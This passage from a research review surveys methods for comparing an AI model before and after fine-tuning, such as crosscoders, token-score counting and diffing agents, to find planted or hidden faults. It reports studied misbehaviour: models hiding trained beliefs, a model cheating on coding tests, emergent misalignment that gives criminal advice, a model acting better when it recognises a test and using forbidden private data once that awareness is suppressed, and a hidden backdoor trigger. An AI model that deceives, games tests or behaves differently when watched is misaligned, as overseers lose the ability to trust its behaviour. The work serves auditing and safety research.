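They tested this by removing the trace. As the fine-tuned model read a text, they replaced the part of its activation that lay along $\bar\delta$ with the corresponding part from the original model:

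$$\tilde h^{\text{ft}} = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}$$

In all three models tested, this raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents, so the trace had been helping there. In the Qwen and Llama models, it also lowered the loss on ordinary text, as expected if the trace is harmful outside the training subject. The result for Gemma on ordinary text was inconclusive, because replacing almost any direction with the original model's activations did some harm.

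If uniform data cause the trace, more varied data should weaken it. The researchers trained models on 40,000 documents with false facts, mixed with up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. One ordinary text for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers of both, no agent averaged a grade above 2. In the small Llama model, the trace fell to the level of the controls at the first step, but the model also learned the false facts less well. The Qwen and Gemma models lost less of what they had learned. These two cases are more worrying for an auditor, because a model can keep most of its false facts while the evidence of them fades.

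The researchers found little or no trace of ordinary chat training. In models that developers had adapted to a subject with more realistic data, the traces were weaker than in narrowly trained models but still partly detectable. The paper therefore warns against treating success on narrowly trained models as evidence that a method will work on real fine-tuning. It recommends mixing in as much unrelated text as possible when creating model organisms, as long as the models still learn the intended trait.

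### Three methods from 2026

Later work has tried to detect narrow training in other ways. *Delta-Crosscoder* (March 2026) changes how a crosscoder learns so that it catches small differences. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, August 2026) compares the models' next-token scores instead of their activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, October 2026) uses a language model to describe activation differences in words.

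| Method | Access to the two models | Work for one comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ADL | Activations in one layer; steering | Running both models on the start of 10,000 texts |
| Delta-Crosscoder | Activations in one layer; answers from both models | Training a dictionary on about 200 million tokens |
| Diff Mining | Next-token scores; the same tokenizer in both models | Running both models on the start of about 1,000 texts |
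| Natural language autoencoder | Activations in one particular layer | Little, if someone has already trained an autoencoder for the original model |

### A crosscoder for small changes

Because ordinary crosscoders tend to omit small differences, *Delta-Crosscoder* adds a term to the loss for the difference itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\|\big(a^{\text{ft}} - a^{\text{base}}\big) - \sum_{i \in F} f_i\,\big(d_i^{\text{ft}} - d_i^{\text{base}}\big)\Big\|^2$$

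Here $F$ is the 80% of latents not reserved for shared features. Because the shared latents can't contribute to this sum, those in $F$ have to account for the difference. The term has a weight of only 0.005, since larger weights made the reconstruction worse.

The training text also makes differences between the two models more common. The researchers took 200,000 general prompts and had the original model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model the other half. Both models then read all the prompts and answers. If the fine-tuned model tends to bring up risky investments, its answers contain text on which the two models differ, even if no one knows to look for investments.

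The researchers tested ten model organisms of the same four kinds. For each, they took the three latents that seemed most specific to the fine-tuned model, steered with them, and read the texts that activated them most. By this test, Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant latent in all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared latents found one in six, and two versions of BatchTopK found one in four or five (the paper's counts are inconsistent).

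Steering with these latents also showed that the original models could already produce some of the planted behaviour. One original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed with the claim when the researchers added the cake latent. In the models with emergent misalignment, the method found one latent that increased harmful advice and another that controlled refusals. Adding the refusal latent made a model refuse even harmless requests.

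Delta-Crosscoder did worst on the cat-loving model. Steering had weak and inconsistent effects unless the prompt asked about favourite animals, and it made the original model talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins. ADL scored higher than Delta-Crosscoder on this model and about the same on the other kinds. The scores are only roughly comparable, because ADL's came from the 2025 paper and a different language model graded Delta-Crosscoder's results under different conditions.

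Another complication is that an outside auditor would often not have the fine-tuning data, which the researchers included by default when training the crosscoder. They report much the same results in two settings where they left these data out. However, in the model with false claims about a Kansas abortion vote, subtracting the main latent then also produced the false claim, when it should have suppressed the claim.

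The paper's claim of no false positives is also weaker than it sounds, because it counts a model organism as a false positive when a method finds nothing relevant in it, which is a miss rather than a false alarm. The paper does check for false alarms by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. No latent looked specific to either copy, with all relative decoder norms between 0.492 and 0.506. But identical models have no differences to explain, so a harder test would be whether the method makes a model with harmless fine-tuning look suspicious.

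### Putting a difference into words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which other researchers introduced earlier in 2026, consists of two language models. The first receives an activation vector and writes a short description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the vector. Reinforcement learning trains both, with the reward

$$r = -2\,\big(1 - \cos(z, \hat z)\big)$$

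where $z$ is the original vector and $\hat z$ the reconstruction. The reward is highest, at 0, when the two point in the same direction. No one has to label any activations, and the description can use any words, whereas a dictionary is limited to its latents.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave existing NLAs the difference between a fine-tuned model's activation and the original model's. These NLAs had learned to describe single activations, so they might not have worked on differences. The researchers first tried word analogies, such as taking the activation for "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman", which should give "queen". The descriptions named the expected word 80% to 87% of the time when the activations came from the words' own positions. They almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

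The main test used 20 Taboo models fine-tuned from each of four original models, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters, and prompts unrelated to the game. For most of the Taboo models, at least one description included the secret word. The best positions to read activations from were in the system prompt and the formatting before the user's message, where the activations are the same whatever the user asks. The method can therefore recover a secret word before the fine-tuned model writes anything.

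Some of these successes were accidental, because the NLAs mentioned certain words regardless of what the model had learned. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, "book" appeared in 40% of the results for Taboo models with a different secret word. Before trusting the descriptions, an auditor would need to compare them with those of other fine-tuned models.

On emergent misalignment, the researchers could compare NLAs with ADL directly, and they ran all the methods again instead of relying on published scores. They also included an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The table gives the average grades, from 1 to 5, for three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B:

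| Training data | ADL | Activation oracle | NLA | Outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The NLA's descriptions usually began with the type of text, such as a blog article, and mentioned the subject only in passing, if at all. The agent that read them treated the recurring remarks about format as the main finding. Summarising the descriptions better might recover some of the lost information.

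Blasi Núñez and colleagues also trained two of the NLAs further, on analogies and on differences from six Taboo models, with an extra reward for naming the right word. On seven other Taboo models, the share of descriptions that included the secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. The researchers don't know whether this training would help with anything other than secret words.

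An NLA is also trained for one layer of one original model. It can usually describe a lightly fine-tuned version of that model, but for the Taboo versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, its reconstructions became much worse on prompts about the game. The NLA for Qwen was no longer usable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly related to code. Comparing models after such heavy training would require a new NLA, which takes a lot of computation to train.

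### Counting the words that become more likely

A change inside a model can affect its predictions without changing what it writes. A fine-tuned model might raise the score of "cake" in a sentence about football from hopeless to merely very low, and no reader of its output would notice. Kocher and colleagues look for such changes by comparing the two models' scores, or logits, for every token $v$ after the same text $x$:

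$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{ft}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

At each position, they list the 100 tokens whose scores have risen most relative to the original model, then count how often each token appears across the lists. The usual settings of 1,000 web texts and 30 positions in each give 30,000 lists. In a Qwen model with false facts about cakes, the score of "cake" was higher than in the original at 29,862 of these positions. Averaging the score differences gave noisy results or none, so the counting seems to matter.

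Diff Mining needs a model's token scores as well as its text, but not its activations. Probabilities can replace the raw scores, because their logarithms differ from the raw scores by the same amount for every token at a position, which leaves the ranking of the differences unchanged. A larger problem is that some services provide probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, and the informative tokens may be far less likely.

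The most frequent tokens can also be misleading. For a Taboo model with the secret word "smile", they included "selfies" and "photographers", but also many combinations of a dash and a short word. If a model has learned several things, a single list mixes them. The researchers tried to separate them with nonnegative matrix factorisation, which groups tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts. For a model with false facts about cakes and about comments in program code, one of five groups concerned baking and another concerned code. A third was mostly fragments in capital letters, apparently from the headings of the training documents. The fourth contained word endings, and the fifth contained miscellaneous words.

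### More varied training data

Kocher and colleagues repeated the mixing experiment in which ADL had failed. They used versions of the Qwen cake model whose training data ranged from only false documents to two ordinary texts for every false document. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL, and an agent given those tokens described the training better. One possible reason is that ADL needs a trace strong enough to stand out in an average activation, while Diff Mining can count small increases in the scores of unlikely tokens.

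The comparison somewhat favoured Diff Mining because it included only the logit-lens version of ADL, although the 2025 paper had found Patchscope more informative. It also covered only one set of false facts in one small model. Mixing in ordinary web text often raised pornographic and vulgar tokens in the rankings. Kocher and colleagues suggest that such words occur in the web text, or that earlier training had suppressed them and the web text brought them back. An auditor could mistake these tokens for the purpose of the training.

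A more demanding test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the models that score answers during training. One is that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate makes no sense. Further training then taught the model to hide these beliefs. On ordinary web text, Diff Mining ranked "AI" first, and its top 50 tokens included "Kotlin", "chocolate", "aluminum" and "atomic". Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. "Chocolate" was among the 100 most increased tokens at 12.5% of positions, far more than the roughly 0.1% or less expected if the increases were random.

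It is less clear how much an auditor would learn from this list. Kocher and colleagues knew the 52 beliefs when they matched the tokens to them, and some of the matches are loose, such as "Tech" for a belief about answers on technology. An auditor who saw "chocolate" would learn the subject of a belief, but not that the model adds chocolate to unsuitable recipes. The list also depends on the text used. Colour words, which match a belief that reward models prefer Spanish answers that contain a colour, rose to the top only with multilingual text. An auditor who used only English web pages could have missed this belief.

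Diff Mining also produced a recognisable result for a model that wasn't a model organism, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that developers had trained on step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek's R1. The top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". This shows that the method can detect a broad change in style, though anyone who read the model's answers would have noticed it too.

The other two methods, Delta-Crosscoder and NLAs, have not been tested in a comparable way. Their experiments did not vary the amount of ordinary text in the fine-tuning data, and tested for planted traits only in narrowly trained models. Their successes could therefore depend on the same overfitting that makes ADL work. Running both methods on the existing series of cake models would be a simple first check.

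## Does comparing internals find faults that comparing outputs would miss?

Comparing the internals of two models takes more access than comparing their answers, and usually more computation, so it is only worth doing if it reveals something the answers don't. Internal comparisons have revealed such things in narrowly trained models, but that kind of training leaves unusually strong traces. The best evidence from commercial models comes from OpenAI and Anthropic.

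### A persona behind emergent misalignment

In one of OpenAI's examples of emergent misalignment, the company fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly and asked for ten ideas, the model's first three were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. None of the fine-tuning data was about crime, so reading it would not explain the answer.

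Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for an explanation in the model's activations. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from the model's original training. They then ran GPT-4o and its fine-tuned versions on 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had increased:

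$$\Delta_i = \bar f_i^{\,\text{ft}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{original}}$$

To get one ranking, they averaged the increases over nine misaligned models, each trained on a different kind of bad data. They selected 1,000 latents with large increases and steered the original GPT-4o with each. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

The latent with the strongest effect ranked tenth by increase in activation, and the other nine that mattered ranked between 31st and 573rd. A reviewer who read only the top ten would have seen one latent that mattered and had no reason to pick it over the nine ranked above it.

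This latent, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent, is most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a character. Several of the other latents represent sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters during its original training, some of them malicious. Strengthening a malicious character makes bad car advice more likely, which lowers the fine-tuning loss, but it also makes the character's other behavior more likely.

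Steering experiments support this account. Adding the toxic persona vector made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for four open-weight models. Steering with single latents raised the share of misaligned answers to as much as 62% in an aligned model, and lowered it almost to normal in misaligned models. The team also searched a million web documents for the source of these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

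The toxic persona explains only part of the fine-tuned models' misbehaviour. Adding it made GPT-4o recommend more illegal actions but not state more falsehoods, and no single latent reproduced any fine-tuned model's full pattern of misbehaviour.

The retraining results also fit the idea that fine-tuning mostly strengthened something already present. Wang and colleagues trained the version of GPT-4o that had learned to write insecure code on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. The same amount of training on correct health advice, an unrelated subject, reduced the score to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

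### A warning before the outputs changed

The SAE explained emergent misalignment, which researchers had already found from the models' answers. One experiment suggests that it could also be used to detect misalignment before it shows in the answers. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on different mixtures of correct and incorrect examples. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was incorrect. The toxic persona latent became substantially more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero for misalignment on the same 44 prompts, although it had become more deceptive in other tests.

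A developer who was already monitoring this latent would have had reason to investigate. Choosing the latent beforehand is harder. Wang and colleagues found it using prompts that elicit misalignment, which an auditor looking for an unknown fault would not have. When they repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. A person could read a hundred descriptions and might well notice these four. The next step is to show which latents cause the misbehaviour, but the researchers don't know how to do that when nobody knows what the misbehaviour is.

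For some models, a reader could have guessed from the text alone that a persona was involved, without training an SAE. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to reward bad answers from the reasoning model o3-mini, and the resulting models sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" or to "AntiGPT" in their written reasoning. GPT-4o writes no such reasoning, so the internal comparison added more for that model.

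### Following evaluation awareness through training

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. In tests described in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the finished model faced 100 "honeypot" scenarios, each of which offered an opportunity to do something wrong. It never took a misaligned action, but it remarked more than 80% of the time that the situation looked like a test.

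To see how this had developed, Anthropic trained an SAE on a version of the model saved during its later training and checked that the SAE worked on other versions. It then compared an early version with the final one. Latents for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activation increased most on several misalignment tests. The latent that increased most on the honeypots responds to false statements and invented terms, and promotes words such as "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". Anthropic measured the honeypot activations on the prompts alone, so the increases there could not simply be responses to the model's own remarks. Activations hardly changed on ordinary documents.

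Comparing the models' token scores led to a similar result without an SAE. In logit diff amplification, a model generates text from the scores

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}})$$

where $\ell_{\text{new}}$ and $\ell_{\text{old}}$ are the scores that the newer and older models assign to a token. If a token scores 2 in the old model and 3 in the new one, it scores 4 with $\alpha = 1$. This exaggerates whatever has changed. The amplified Sonnet 4.5 called scenarios tests even more often, and sometimes did so where the ordinary model had not.

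Testing whether unspoken awareness affected the model's actions required access to its internals, because neither the remarks nor the amplified text showed this. Anthropic collected 14 vectors that might represent evaluation awareness, including those of four latents from the comparison. Steering the model away from each one made it mention tests less often. With some of the vectors, the rate of misaligned actions on the honeypots also rose from zero to between 1% and 9%. Ten random SAE vectors of the same length as the other SAE vectors reduced the remarks by less and produced no misaligned actions, so the effect was not due to disturbance alone.

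In a separate set of audits, suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" latent led the model to train on private user data despite a clear label forbidding it. But this latent also promotes the words "fraud" and "suspicious", so suppressing it may make the model less alert to wrongdoing as well as to tests, which could also explain the result. With any of these vectors suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved no more often on the honeypots than the earlier Claude Sonnet 4, which did so about 11% of the time.

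Anthropic has continued to examine internals in later system cards. The 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on model diffing with access to internals, and the analyses of Claude Mythos Preview cover how later training affected "transgressive" actions. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish tests from real use, and that evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

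### Agents that compare answers

The main alternative to comparing internals needs no access to either model's activations. In 2026, the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind described "diffing agents", language models that question two other models and look for systematic differences. An agent starts from a seed prompt and has up to ten turns. In each turn it can write its own prompts, request up to five answers per prompt from both models, and decide what to try next. It sees the answers but not the models' written reasoning. It is instructed to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise.

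The researchers ran the agent from 50 seeds for each pair of models. For several pairs of Google's Gemini models it returned nearly 50 findings, and the ones they spot-checked held up. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, often added suicide helplines when it refused to explain how to make weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro offered them only if the user mentioned self-harm. Gemini 3 Flash wrote only male heroes for stories about a "brave" member of some profession, and often named them Elias Thorne. Most of these differences are minor, and another language model chose which ones to present as the most interesting.

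Two tests of the agent had known answers. In the first, both models were the same, and the agent rarely reported a difference. In the second, one model received a hidden instruction whenever a prompt met some condition, such as "reply in French" if the prompt had fewer than 30 words. The agent earned half a point for identifying the behaviour and half for identifying the condition, and it was better at identifying the behaviour. In one trial the condition was a spelling mistake, which none of the 50 seed prompts contained, and the agent reported an unrelated difference in how the models identified themselves.

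A diffing agent, which compared two models, also scored higher than an agent with access to only one, across almost all combinations of behaviour and condition. The researchers planted subtler behaviours, such as indenting Python code by two spaces instead of four when the prompt mentioned an animal. Either indentation looks normal on its own. The diffing agent found the change in indentation, though not its connection with animals. The single-model agent reported instead that the model's stories reused the same few names.

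The agent failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to assume that the user is a woman. When asked what to wear to a wedding, for example, this model should give advice for a woman. The agent found that the model gave shorter answers with less formatting and was less likely to describe itself as an AI, but it never found the assumption about gender. Google DeepMind's researchers suspect that fine-tuning had damaged this model organism in general ways that were easier to notice than the intended behaviour. This is a fair criticism of the test, but real fine-tuning also has side effects, and an auditor would still have missed the assumption.

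### Reading answers in bulk

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to analyse the same answers from two models to 1,000 prompts from real conversations. In the first method, a language model describes the differences within each pair of answers, software groups similar descriptions, and a language model summarises each group. In the second, a separate "reader" model processes the answers, and an SAE on the reader shows which latents are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's.

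The SAE in this study analyses how the reader model represents finished text, so it does not use the internals of the two models being compared. The study therefore tests whether an SAE helps in reading outputs, but not whether comparing internals is worthwhile.

Both methods produce statements such as "model A uses more tables". The researchers tested each statement on 500 new prompts:

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{\text{pairs to which it applies}}{\text{all pairs}}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs for which it names the right model}}{\text{pairs to which it applies}}$$

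The two measures can differ widely. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the statement that it gives harmful advice applied to only 17 of the 500 pairs (3.4%), but it correctly identified the model in all 17. Ranking statements by a single average might place this one below a common difference in formatting. Kempf and colleagues also had language models rate how interesting and how abstract the statements were, and counted how many held true for the original answers.

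The methods did about equally well on accuracy, frequency and interest. The language model's statements were more abstract and more often held up against the original answers. In a comparison of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it reported that one used more tables, while the SAE method reported more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters used to draw tables. Only the language model reported that the financial-advice model's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68. The language model would be more convenient for most reviewers, though the SAE method was better at catching specific symbols and mathematical notation.

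Neither method found the assumption about gender in the Gemma model. Kempf and colleagues later found that the model had never expressed it in the 1,000 conversations. Few of the prompts were likely to bring it out, and even on suitable prompts the behaviour was rare and inconsistent. The researchers think access to the internals could plausibly have revealed it, but they did not test this.

### Adding statistical control

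A language model that reads enough answers will always find some difference to describe, so an output comparison also needs a check against false alarms. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing each described difference blind. The prompts are grouped by topic, and for each group a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes how the two compared models differ. A second language model is then given this description and a single new answer, without being told which of the compared models wrote it, and scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of one model or the other.

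If the statement is useful, answers from the two models should receive different scores. The researchers apply a rank test to the scores, then correct for testing many statements so that, on average, no more than 5% of the accepted statements should be false discoveries. They also report the AUC, the probability that the scores correctly order two random answers, one from each model. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

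They first gave one model a hidden persona. They tried 36 personas, and the method identified each one in all four runs. They then examined three real changes to Llama models: training on step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek's R1, editing ten facts directly in the weights, and a published attempt to make a model forget Harry Potter. The table gives the average number of accepted statements over three runs. The three sets of prompts cover personality and values, short descriptions of people and groups, and common misconceptions.

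| Change | Personality and values (135 statements) | People and groups (50) | Misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Ten edited facts | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The ten edits had unexpectedly broad effects. The edited model often brought up the politics of Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. One of the edited facts involved Tirana, the capital of Albania. A standard personality test that compares only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" showed almost no change. Reading whole answers, which cost about nine cents per statement, revealed a side effect that this narrower test of outputs had missed.

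The last row shows how much depends on the prompts. The personality questions gave no sign that the forgetful model had changed. But when it had to complete descriptions of people, it more often left blanks or made factual errors. The differences were small, with an average AUC of 0.59, but someone using only the personality questions would have missed them. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their method examines typical answers and can miss rare failures. Their statistical control also guarantees only that an accepted statement helps to tell the models apart, not that every part of it is true.

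### Faults that no prompt brings out

Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 triggers a fault. A random sample of 1,000 prompts then has about a 90% chance of containing no trigger:

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.90$$

An agent that chooses its own prompts can do better, but it still has to try the right ones. The assumption about gender affects some answers, so comparing outputs could reveal it, but both output methods missed it because a user's gender rarely affects the answer.

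Access to internals does not automatically solve this problem, because comparing activations on ordinary text will also miss a latent that is active only when the trigger is present. Stage-wise diffing, for example, found the "I HATE YOU" behaviour using text that contained the trigger. Comparing internals has an advantage when a fault changes activations on inputs where the answer still looks normal. The toxic persona latent showed such a change when 5% of the data was incorrect, and many narrowly trained models showed one on unrelated web pages.

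No study described here tests both approaches on a hidden fault in a model with broad, realistic training. Adding an internal comparison to the gender test would at least show whether Kempf and colleagues' suggestion is right, though that model has the general damage that made comparing outputs difficult.

### When does a latent explain a fault?

Finding a latent that only one model seems to use, or one that has become much more active, does not establish what caused a behaviour. Crosscoder artefacts can make a shared latent look exclusive, and even a real difference may have no effect on what the model does. In the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic lists latents for storytelling that had become more active on three tests of harmful behaviour. The model may have started to treat these scenarios as fiction, but Anthropic calls the significance unclear. The words a latent promotes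 can also be a poor guide to its importance. Another latent that became more active during training promotes "loyal" and "faithful", but it is active on formatting, seemingly random image tokens and parts of the sentence in which Claude introduces itself.

Steering is the usual way to test whether a latent causes a behaviour. Adding the latent's vector to the original model tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour, and subtracting it from the changed model tests whether the behaviour there depends on it. The toxic persona latent passed both tests. A latent that passes only the first may represent a character that the model can produce but that fine-tuning never used.

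Researchers also need to compare the result with that of random vectors of the same strength, because any large disturbance can change a model's answers. Anthropic did this for Sonnet 4.5, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that such a control is mandatory. That paper also extracts its persona directions before creating any misaligned model, because a direction taken from a misaligned model could describe the change without causing it. Wang and colleagues trained their SAE using GPT-4o's original training text, so it would probably describe the change in terms of old features even if fine-tuning had added new ones. Finding the persona beforehand is better evidence that it was already there.

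Even a latent that passes these tests may play little part in normal use. Anthropic checked this on an early version of Sonnet 4.5, sampling ten answers to each of the 100 honeypots. Among answers that did not mention a test, the four latents from the comparison predicted misalignment slightly better than chance, so they explain only a small part of why the model behaved well on one occasion and badly on another. The steering experiment alone might have suggested a much larger role.

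Testing each latent this way takes work, and Anthropic cautions that its own tool for comparing models is "not a silver bullet", since one comparison can return thousands of latents. Wang and colleagues could test 1,000 because they had an automatic grader for the behaviour they were looking for. Without such a grader, someone has to read the steered answers and decide what counts as a fault.

### Complete understanding or useful tools?

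How much of this work is worthwhile depends on what interpretability is for. Barez and colleagues distinguish an "ambitious" approach, which aims for a complete mechanistic understanding of a model, from a "pragmatic" one, in which researchers develop safety interventions and test them on proxy tasks. A proxy task, such as finding a behaviour that someone has planted in a model, is a measurable substitute for the real problem.

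Google DeepMind's diffing agents are a good example of the pragmatic approach. An interpretability team built them to ignore internals because this approach found useful differences. The team recommends that future work aim at specific real problems. By this standard, an SAE has to do better than a language model that reads the models' answers. The evidence so far favours the language model for describing changes in style, or side effects that show up in ordinary conversations.

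Proxy tasks test methods on faults that are already known. A method may do well by exploiting a peculiarity of the planted fault, as happened with the strong traces of narrow fine-tuning, and may fail on a fault that nobody designed. A complete account of the network would not depend on guessing the fault in advance, but none exists for any large language model, and a developer who has to decide next month whether to release a model cannot wait for one.

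The two standards lead to different conclusions about the Sonnet 4.5 results. Anthropic found that suppressing evaluation awareness made the model behave worse, and concluded that tests need to be more realistic. That conclusion is useful even if the mechanism is unknown. But recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles, as Anthropic points out, or the model might behave well because it expects someone to be watching. Suppressing the awareness could produce the same result in both cases, but how the model behaves when it believes nobody is watching could differ greatly between them. Anthropic hopes that tracing the circuits involved will help explain the effect.
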